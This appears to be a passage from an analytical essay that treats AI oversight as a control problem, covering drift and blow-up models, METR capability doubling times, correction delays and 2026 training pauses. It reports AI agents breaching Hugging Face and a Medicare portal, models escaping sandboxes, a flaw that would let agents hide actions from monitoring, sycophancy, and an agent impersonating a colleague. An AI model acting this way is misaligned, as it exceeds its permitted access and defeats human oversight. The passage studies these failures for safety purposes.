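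EleutherAI found support for one prediction, that newer tests reveal more misbehaviour in the same older models. Anthropic's reports show this pattern, but any steady improvement in testing would produce it, whether or not uncooperative work can copy itself. A stronger test is the prediction that observed misbehaviour will rise faster as AI takes over development, if safety effort stays the same. If AI did most of the development work and observed misbehaviour stayed flat without extra effort on monitoring or repair, the central case would be wrong.

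### A recurrence for drift

A simpler model follows drift from one round of self-improvement to the next. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measure how far an AI system has moved from its starting behaviour and approximate the expected drift Δ after each cycle by

Δ(c+1) = LΔ(c) + Lμ

where μ is the average improvement in quality per cycle and L is an amplification factor. The recurrence has the same form as the one for misalignment passed from one generation of models to the next, so it is stable only if L is below 1. The total then approaches Lμ/(1 - L), which is μ for L = 0.5, 9μ for L = 0.9 and 99μ for L = 0.99. If an outside check removed a fraction of the drift in each cycle, a system with L = 1.5 would be stable only if that fraction was more than a third.

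The meaning of L is the weak point. Sahoo and colleagues introduce it as a limit on how much drift can change when quality changes. Under that assumption, new drift adds to all of the old drift, so the total can keep growing however small L is. To get a stable recurrence, they also use L to shrink the old drift, without explaining why it should shrink.

Their experiments don't settle the question because they don't include an estimate of L. They had a language model, Qwen3-8B, revise its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks for up to 20 cycles. Each cycle gave the model feedback in a new prompt without retraining it, so only its answers drifted, and a successor couldn't inherit that drift. Quality rose by 18.3 percent in coding, 16.8 percent in mathematics and 3.8 percent in truthfulness. Average drift levelled off after three to five cycles, at about 0.35 in coding and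 mathematics and 0.38 to 0.40 in truthfulness, below the danger threshold of 0.44.

That result offers limited reassurance, because the procedure stopped any task whose drift passed the danger line, and Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without safeguards. The drift index compares the wording, meaning and layout of each answer with those of the first, so correcting a mistake also counts as drift. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled down before the 20-cycle limit, 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another. A better test would estimate L on some tasks and then predict the drift on others. The recurrence would fail this test if drift kept rising where L was clearly below 1.

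### Growth that becomes infinite in finite time

An exponential has a fixed doubling time, so a controller that is fast enough now will be fast enough later. If growth depends more strongly than that on size, this is no longer true. The simplest example is

x' = ax²

Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x(0) - 1/x(t) = at, and therefore

x(t) = x(0) / (1 - ax(0)t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(ax(0)), where x becomes infinite, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up. If x starts at 1 and a is 0.1 per year, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 years and the third 1.25 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years.

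A correction with delay τ comes too late if x has reached 1/(aτ) when people notice the problem, because x becomes infinite by the time the correction takes effect. Near any value of x, a small deviation grows at the rate p = 2ax, so pτ rises with x. However short the delay, x eventually grows too large for a correction to work in time.

People can still succeed if they act early enough. Suppose their strongest correction can lower x at a rate of U = 1.6 per year. This outweighs the growth only while ax² is less than U, so x must be below 4. In the example, x reaches 4 after 7.5 years, so people who need a year to respond have to start before year 6.5. Cutting the delay to six months postpones that deadline by six months, while doubling U postpones it by about nine months.

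Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, generalise the example. Let I be capability and suppose that I' is at least aI^n. If n is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite no later than

T = I(0)^(1-n) / (a(n - 1))

With the numbers above, this gives a blow-up time of 10 years for n = 2, 20 years for n = 1.5 and 100 years for n = 1.1. If I' never exceeds a fixed multiple of I, no blow-up occurs. These results are theorems, so data can only test whether their assumptions describe real AI development.

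Physical limits are the paper's main reason for thinking that blow-up can be ruled out. Computing takes electricity, and erasing one bit of information requires an energy of at least k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second. Real chips use far more energy per operation, so this ceiling is very high. Memory and data links impose lower ones. Jafari and colleagues take the lowest of the ceilings, φ, and assume

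I' ≤ Φ(I)φ

where Φ(I) describes how capability affects the improvement gained from a given amount of processing. They propose to keep φ low with power caps, limits on computing jobs and data flow, and tests that a system must pass before development continues.

But a ceiling on φ prevents blow-up only if Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I. If Φ is I², capability can still become infinite at t = 1/(φI(0)), and halving the power only doubles the time until then. Ruling out blow-up therefore requires an assumption about feedback as well as the physical caps. Even when the caps prevent blow-up, they allow exponential growth, which may be too fast for people to correct.

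The paper suggests estimating n from records of capability and testing whether it exceeds 1. If the data don't show that it does, and the physical ceilings hold with a suitable Φ, the system is classed as safe from blow-up. The test therefore favors a finding of safety, because noisy or sparse data will usually fail to show that n is above 1. The estimate also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If capability doubles every year, n is 1, but its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so measuring on a log scale gives an n of 0.

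Growth can also be faster than exponential and still be finite at every time. For example, the equation x' = x ln x has the solution x(t) = x(0)^(e^t), whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions argues that such growth is an important and neglected possibility. It also shows that blow-up requires the generation time, the time for one pass round the feedback loop, to fall rapidly towards zero.

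Adding a delay to the earlier example shows why. In x'(t) = ax(t - τ_d)², growth depends on a past value of x, which is finite, so x stays finite throughout the next period τ_d, and the same argument applies to every later period. If each new AI system needs at least a few weeks of training and testing, capability can't become infinite in finite time. But the doubling time would keep shrinking and would eventually become shorter than any fixed response time, unless progress reached a limit first.

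### How the models compare with the control theorems

Ratios of speeds determine the outcome in several of these models, as in control theory. EleutherAI's ρ compares the speed of repair with the growth of AI work, and the bound R^(τ/τ_d) compares the response time with the development cycle. SAHOO's L corresponds to e^(ph), the factor by which an unstable mode grows between measurements. That factor is above 1 exactly when p is positive.

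Bode's integral and the related bounds assume a plant whose instability grows at a fixed rate p. But in Burtsev's model and in models with finite-time blow-up, the growth rate changes with the system's state, as it did in the Chernobyl reactor. A controller designed for the current rate would then have no guaranteed stability margin later.

None of the models describes in much detail the person or institution doing the correcting. In EleutherAI's model, repair starts as soon as developers have documented a fault and proceeds at a steady rate. The model has no waiting period, no false alarms and no repairs that make matters worse, so it can't show the overshoot or amplified measurement errors that a long delay causes in a control loop. The models from Burtsev and Cunningham's group have no controller. Together, the models give some idea of how the system to be controlled might behave, but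 they don't test whether the speed limits apply to human oversight.

Data constrain these models very little. Burtsev chose his gains to produce different kinds of future, EleutherAI assumed its rate of self-copying, Sahoo and colleagues did not measure L, and the theorems on blow-up don't determine the actual value of n. The historical estimates behind the economists' threshold are the firmest numbers, but they come from a time when people did the research.

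In robotics, too, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that no physical study had yet isolated a gain due to recursion. Their review, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, covers robots that learn from their own practice. They propose a two-round experiment to test whether what a system learns from its first improvement makes it better at producing the next. A similar experiment on AI development could compare successors built with the newest AI tools to successors built with older ones, using the same staff and computing budget. It would measure Burtsev's gain g directly, and if researchers also tracked misbehaviour, it would show whether faults grow from one generation to the next.

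## How fast AI changes and how long correction takes

Applying the speed limits to AI requires knowing how fast faults grow (p) and how long a correction takes (τ). Dated incidents give some idea of τ. The long series of measurements track what AI systems can do, not how fast their faults grow, so they don't measure p. The growth rate of capability can stand in for p in a worked example, but the result is not a measurement of risk.

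### Doubling times

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks, up from 170. The horizon still doubled every 196 days over the whole period, but it doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

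The 89-day figure is the least certain of these. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 but no range for the trend since 2024, which was 109 days on the older set of tasks. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* plots METR's results up to April 2026 and reports a doubling time of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. A doubling time of about four months is therefore better supported for recent years.

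The newest models are close to the limit of what these tasks can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In the January set, only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it takes almost eleven months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

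Errors in the horizons matter less for p, because p depends only on how fast the horizons grow, and an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, for instance because METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

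METR published two further studies in November 2026. In the first, four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the factor could be from 1.3 to 3, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On Anthropic's index of test results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before.

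Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the published data also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the data from public models alone could be read as a one-off step, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

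The other study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended METR's tests to harder work. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the study found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

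### Research tasks inside the companies

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike much real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents complete actual research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours.

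METR fits a logistic curve to success rates to find a time horizon. We can do roughly the same with OpenAI's figures by placing each at the middle of its range on a log scale. The 50 percent horizon then rises from about 51 minutes in March to 133 minutes in October, doubling in about five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, and at that pace it would take about a year and a half to double. The 80 percent result is fragile because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported on, but it shows that the same records can yield very different values of p, depending on how reliable the AI has to be.

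In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam bases his case against the faster forecasts mainly on this gap. He estimates the 80 percent horizon on real research tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 to 41 times as long. A constant gap would not affect p, but Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, the horizon for reliable work on real tasks takes far longer than 89 days to double.

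He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The redactions make it hard for anyone outside Anthropic to settle the disagreement.

There may be no single correct rate of AI progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. For example, pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's figures, reported in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, show little difference in this loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Within the same period, METR's time horizon rose about 60-fold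 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both measurements can be right because the loss leaves out later training, where most of OpenAI's progress in those years took place.

### How long corrections have taken

The table lists four cases in which developers or outsiders had to notice a fault and act on it. In the first, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The other three involve AI agents that gained access to computer systems outside their assigned tasks.

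| Case | Began | Noticed | Contained | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | 27 April | 28–29 April | 29 April |
| Breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | OpenAI acted from 20 July | 16 July |
| Access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme | June 2026 | By September | By September | September 2026 |
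| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | April 2026 | By 30 July | — | 30 July 2026 |

According to OpenAI's posts on the GPT-4o update, the company noticed the problem within two days and began restoring the previous version a day later. It could move that fast because a working earlier model was available. If earlier versions had shared the fault, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model or limit its use.

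The correction at Hugging Face came too late to affect the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI could still contain its agents and prevent another attack.

Anthropic disclosed its incidents 13 to 17 weeks after the first one, depending on when in April that one happened. This is an upper limit on how long the company took to notice, because a developer can fix a fault at once and publish months later. Disclosure can lag far behind the event. In November, dprkay linked to a brief OpenAI report about a separate breach of OpenAI's own research infrastructure on 19 July. The delay that matters to the developer ends when its correction takes effect, but regulators and other companies often can't start responding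 until the incident is public.

Laws take even longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, 1,198 days later. The original draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and legislators added these rules during the negotiations. Many of a law's duties apply only some time after it enters into force.

These incidents are a selected sample. It leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet, which makes delays look shorter than they are. It also leaves out many faults that engineers fix within hours and never report publicly, which has the opposite effect. It is not known which bias is larger. Companies also control much of what outsiders see. According to Mother Jones, organisations such as METR get access only when company policies allow it.

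### From doubling time to response time

The following conversion treats METR's time horizon as if it were a deviation that people were trying to hold steady. It only illustrates the arithmetic and does not estimate how fast people must correct AI.

If the horizon doubles every 89 days, then

1/p = 89 / ln 2 ≈ 128 days

Under Stein's rule that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times p, the response time should then be about 13 days. It rises to 19 days if the doubling time is 129 days, and to 28 if it is 196. The response time could also be shorter. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a gain of five points on a general capability index corresponds to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. If this also holds for Anthropic's index, and the index keeps to the recent trend of 29 points a year that dprkay uses, the horizon doubles every 63 days and the response time falls to nine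 days.

The growth during a delay, e^(pτ), equals 2 raised to the number of doubling times in it.

| Delay | Doubling every 89 days | Every 129 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days, from the start of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's response | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 84 days, a plausible length for the Medicare case | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Two years | 300 | 50 | 13 |
| 1,198 days, from proposal to force for the EU AI Act | 11,000 | 620 | 69 |

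The choice of doubling time hardly matters for a delay of days, but it changes the answer more than twentyfold for a delay of two years and about 160-fold for the EU AI Act. The conversion is therefore most sensitive to the doubling time, its weakest input, when the correction is a law, the slowest form. At the fastest of these rates, a delay of 84 days breaks the tenfold rule but is still shorter than the 128 days at which proportional feedback would fail.

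### Why the conversion may mislead

No published data series measures how fast misalignment grows when nobody corrects it, and growth in capability is a different quantity. If a fault doesn't amplify itself, p is zero however fast capability grows. The EU's legislative process did not involve a fault that became 11,000 times larger.

The GPT-4o update shows how harm can build up while the fault causing it stays the same. The model's tendency to flatter stayed roughly constant during the few days it was in use, because nobody was retraining it. Withdrawing it more slowly would have increased the total harm in proportion to the extra time and use, but would not have made the fault harder to remove.

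Faults could also grow much more slowly than capability. Under the most pessimistic self-copying assumption in EleutherAI's model, the uncooperative share of AI work doubles in about eight months if nobody corrects it. At that rate, an 84-day delay allows growth by a factor of 1.3, and a two-year delay by a factor of 8, compared with 300 in the table. But a fault that copied itself from agent to agent might double in hours, much faster than capability, and measuring the time horizon would not reveal it.

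It is no easier to compare the growth of AI's capability with the growth of people's ability to control it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a gap between the two but note that neither capability nor control has an agreed scale. They add that even a widening gap would not prove that control had become inadequate, since existing safeguards might still leave enough margin.

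The time OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026. At that rate it would double in about ten months, while METR's horizon, which measures task length, doubles in three or four. But research time and task length are different quantities, so we can't tell from these rates whether oversight is falling behind. The increase in safety work accelerated after OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident, so the company did strengthen its correction loop after a failure, but this took months.

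### Correction within a task

People correct AI through at least two loops, which run at very different speeds. The first runs while an agent works on a task, over minutes to days. The second runs between model generations, when developers change how the next model behaves, over weeks to months. A delay that does no harm in the second loop can make correction come too late in the first.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied the task loop in 95 failed runs of six systems, each made up of several cooperating AI agents. They recorded where the first fault entered each run, when it became visible and whether anything had contradicted it in between. The median fault entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its first visible symptom was 67 percent of the run's length.

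The systems usually had the information they needed to correct themselves. In 72 percent of the runs, some observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

In one example, an agent had to get the location of a software repository from a colleague through a company chat. The agent renamed its account after that colleague, sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, so a person checking once an hour would have missed the whole episode. The account kept its new name after the run, so resetting the agent would not have undone the damage.

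Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. They favour checks independent of the agent, such as a judge that reads the evidence the agent neglected and repeated comparisons of the agent's beliefs with its surroundings. Such checks can run at the agent's speed.

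The study includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves and succeed. That selection also partly explains its finding that errors often persist until the end. A language model annotated the runs. In 37 of the 88 runs where human labels allowed a comparison, it placed the origin of the fault earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. Some difference is expected, because the two labels answer different questions. Wang and colleagues also don't measure a growth rate, and many of these errors persisted or spread to later steps without necessarily getting larger.

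The Hugging Face breach is a better candidate for self-amplification, because it involved many agents in contact with each other. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If one agent began it and the number of participants grew exponentially over three days, that number would have doubled every seven or eight hours. OpenAI responded after nine days, or about 28 doubling times, long after there would have been no agents left to recruit.

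That calculation depends on how the agents joined. If many of them arrived at the same plan independently, the attack had no unstable mode, and the count of 700 is not evidence of a growth rate. A record of when each agent joined, and which messages it had read first, could show whether they joined independently. But even without any amplification, a response that takes nine days is too slow to stop an attack that lasts three.

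### Correction between model generations

Developers have more time between model generations, but new models still arrive quickly. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If developers don't finish a correction before one release, it may have to wait for the next, unless they can restore an older model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Measurement alone can use up much of the available time. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although its roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day. The rest of the time goes to setting up the model, fixing broken tasks, restarting runs and checking whether the model cheated. In the worked example with an 89-day doubling time, that evaluation would use about half or all of the 13 available days before anyone decides what to change.

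Deeper investigations take longer. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November, 85 days after it began. Capability that doubles every 89 days would grow by a factor of 1.9 in that time. METR could include new internal models as they appeared, so its findings were less than 85 days out of date. Testing for one known fault may also be much faster than estimating a company's overall progress.

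AI could shorten this loop by taking over parts of the measurement. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models. In METR's November study, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. AI therefore already speeds up routine monitoring, but people still have to work out what to test for. If that step stays slow as development accelerates, it will determine the delay of the whole loop.

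On this evidence, the task loop is nearer its limit. Agents can act within minutes, but people noticed some of the known incidents only after days or months. Even where a human response would come too late, developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent can reach, requiring approval for actions that are hard to undo, or stopping it automatically.

If faults grew as fast as capability between generations, corrections that take a few weeks would be close to what the tenfold rule requires, while corrections that take several months would fall short. Nobody knows how fast faults grow from one model to the next, so the true margin could be much larger or smaller. A fault that evaluations miss would have no correction time to measure, because nobody would have started to correct it.

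## Attempts to slow AI development or speed up oversight

When a controller is too slow for the system it controls, engineers can slow the system or speed up the controller. In 2026, AI companies tried both by pausing some of their training and using AI systems to search for faults in the companies' safeguards. The pauses lasted only weeks and other research continued, so they are weak evidence about what a long slowdown would achieve.

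### Three training pauses

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to run in. A second pause followed in September. Anthropic's pause came last. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as part of a wider plan to slow the industry.

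| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models OpenAI meant to deploy | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
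| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company raised its own standard | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI spent much of the September pause testing its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network and barred internet access before restarting training.

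Millidge's argument for pausing between rounds of self-improvement depends on people measuring the system accurately while it isn't changing, and OpenAI's measurements may have been incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. Without an independent retest, outsiders can't tell whether 11 days were enough.

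One flaw from the September tests shows how long a correction can take to reach the people who need it, even after developers have made it. The flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had removed the root cause from the source code in February, before anyone knew that it made the program vulnerable, but they didn't release a new version at the time, so anyone using the released version still had the flaw.

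UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its delay to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were due to follow. The company also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the security work by January.

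Outsiders can't check the length of this delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two models on 9 November. In the comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. The best evidence that the date moved is the prospectus Anthropic filed before its stock market listing, which mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would have carried legal risk.

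### How much time a pause gains

A pause in AI development may delay dangerous capabilities by far less time than the pause lasts. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delay. In the model, six weeks without pretraining delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research on better methods continues while pretraining is stopped.

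Amodei also proposed that when a company finishes a significantly more capable model, it should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The longer estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. All these estimates are medians of wide distributions from a forecasting model that nobody can yet test.

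Burtsev's model of self-improvement is a reason to expect repeated waits to do more than a single pause. In the model, a lead in capability can grow no faster than (ln R)/τ_d, where R is the reproduction number and τ_d is the development delay. A wait in every cycle lengthens τ_d and so lowers this ceiling, whereas a single pause leaves τ_d unchanged once work resumes. If τ_d is 75 days, about the gap between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a 14-day wait in each cycle lowers the ceiling by 16 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lowers it by 44 to 55 percent.

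METR's study of Anthropic took 85 days from start to publication. In the same model, with R = 1.5, a lead could grow in that time by a factor of up to 1.6 without a waiting period, or up to 1.3 with a 75-day wait. These figures are for capability. A waiting period would slow the growth of a fault only if the fault spreads through AI systems helping to build their successors.

Safety and security work would be exempt from Anthropic's waiting period. The people correcting faults could therefore use the newest model while the people improving capabilities used an older one, which would slow the plant without slowing the controller. The effect depends largely on which work the company counts as safety or security. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can also make it a better researcher. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt.

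### Pacing the whole frontier

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools for one, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing alone. They thought society had very little control authority, or ability to influence the system, over the pace of AI, and they wanted to build some before it was needed.

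Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a three-step plan for pacing AI development on 12 September. First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access, to check whether each company follows its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and has since started working with such evaluators. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same within the day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

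Amodei said it was time to act because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had behaved in a way that would have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He had seen little point in the slowdown others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

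Those who want a slowdown disagree mainly about whether a year or two would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will make AI turn out well. Neither side has a measurement of how quickly alignment research reduces the risk, so nobody can calculate how long a slowdown should be.

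They also disagree about what a law should limit. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use to improve their models. Amodei prefers thresholds, which would forbid companies to train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until their safeguards are good enough. A threshold lets development go on as fast as safety work permits, so it wastes less time if safety work goes well. But it relies on somebody measuring the risk correctly, and Lifland argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgements. Inspectors could enforce a cap by measuring only how much computing power companies use. But a cap slows safe and unsafe work alike, and companies can still speed up by using their computers more efficiently.

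On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to the Chinese edition of a UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, this ceiling would rise in steps as safety methods improved. To move up a step, a company would have to show reliable protection against the risks at that level. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI also reports that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. If so, the ceiling would at some point stop development until monitoring caught up, provided companies noticed and reported the decline.

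### Whether rivals keep going

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to someone less careful. One of StanislavKrym's readers illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If Anthropic believes that things have an 80 percent chance of going right when it develops AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. This example compares racing with stopping altogether, but a company with a lead of a few months can slow down somewhat and still be ahead. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of six weeks uses up a substantial part of the lead.

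The argument also assumes that rivals progress at the same speed whatever the leader does, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and avoid expensive mistakes. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers lose some of these advantages. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

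Burtsev's model of several laboratories leads to a similar result. In his example, learning from each other raises the reproduction number of three laboratories from 0.6 for each to 1.1 for the group, just above the threshold. If one laboratory stops altogether, each of the other two can learn from only one other, and the group's number falls to 0.85, which takes the whole industry below the threshold. But if each laboratory's own number were 0.8, the group's would fall only from 1.3 to 1.05, still above the threshold. The objection that rivals keep going is therefore stronger if each laboratory can sustain its own acceleration than if progress depends on what they learn from each other. No one has measured which is closer to the truth.

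ChinaTalk's other scenario, in which American companies build models as fast as before but release them later, would protect the lead better because rivals would have fewer new models to learn from. It would do little to improve the correction loop between model generations, because the newest model would still help build its successor inside the company. Any fault passed from one to the next would grow at the same rate as before.

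The companies' public agreement has not yet produced a joint slowdown. One obstacle is that competitors who agree to slow down together may be forming an illegal cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Laws could remove that risk, but President Donald Trump was sceptical of the calls for a slowdown, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI, disagreed with them. Amodei accepts that legislation may take too long and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same, so any one rival could prevent the slowdown.

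### Overseers as fast as the systems they check

The other way to help a slow control loop is to speed up the controller, and an AI overseer can work as fast as the system it checks. In OpenAI's September tests, for example, the company's agents found flaws that its staff had missed, and within 11 days the staff had repaired enough of them to resume training. Agents like these should get faster as AI systems do, so finding flaws need not fall behind.

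Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a formula for how often such an overseer should check. Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right with a probability of at least c, provided that all the earlier steps were right. The chance that L steps in a row are all correct is then at least c^L. If that chance should not fall below a target r, the overseer has to check at least once every

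L = ln r / ln c

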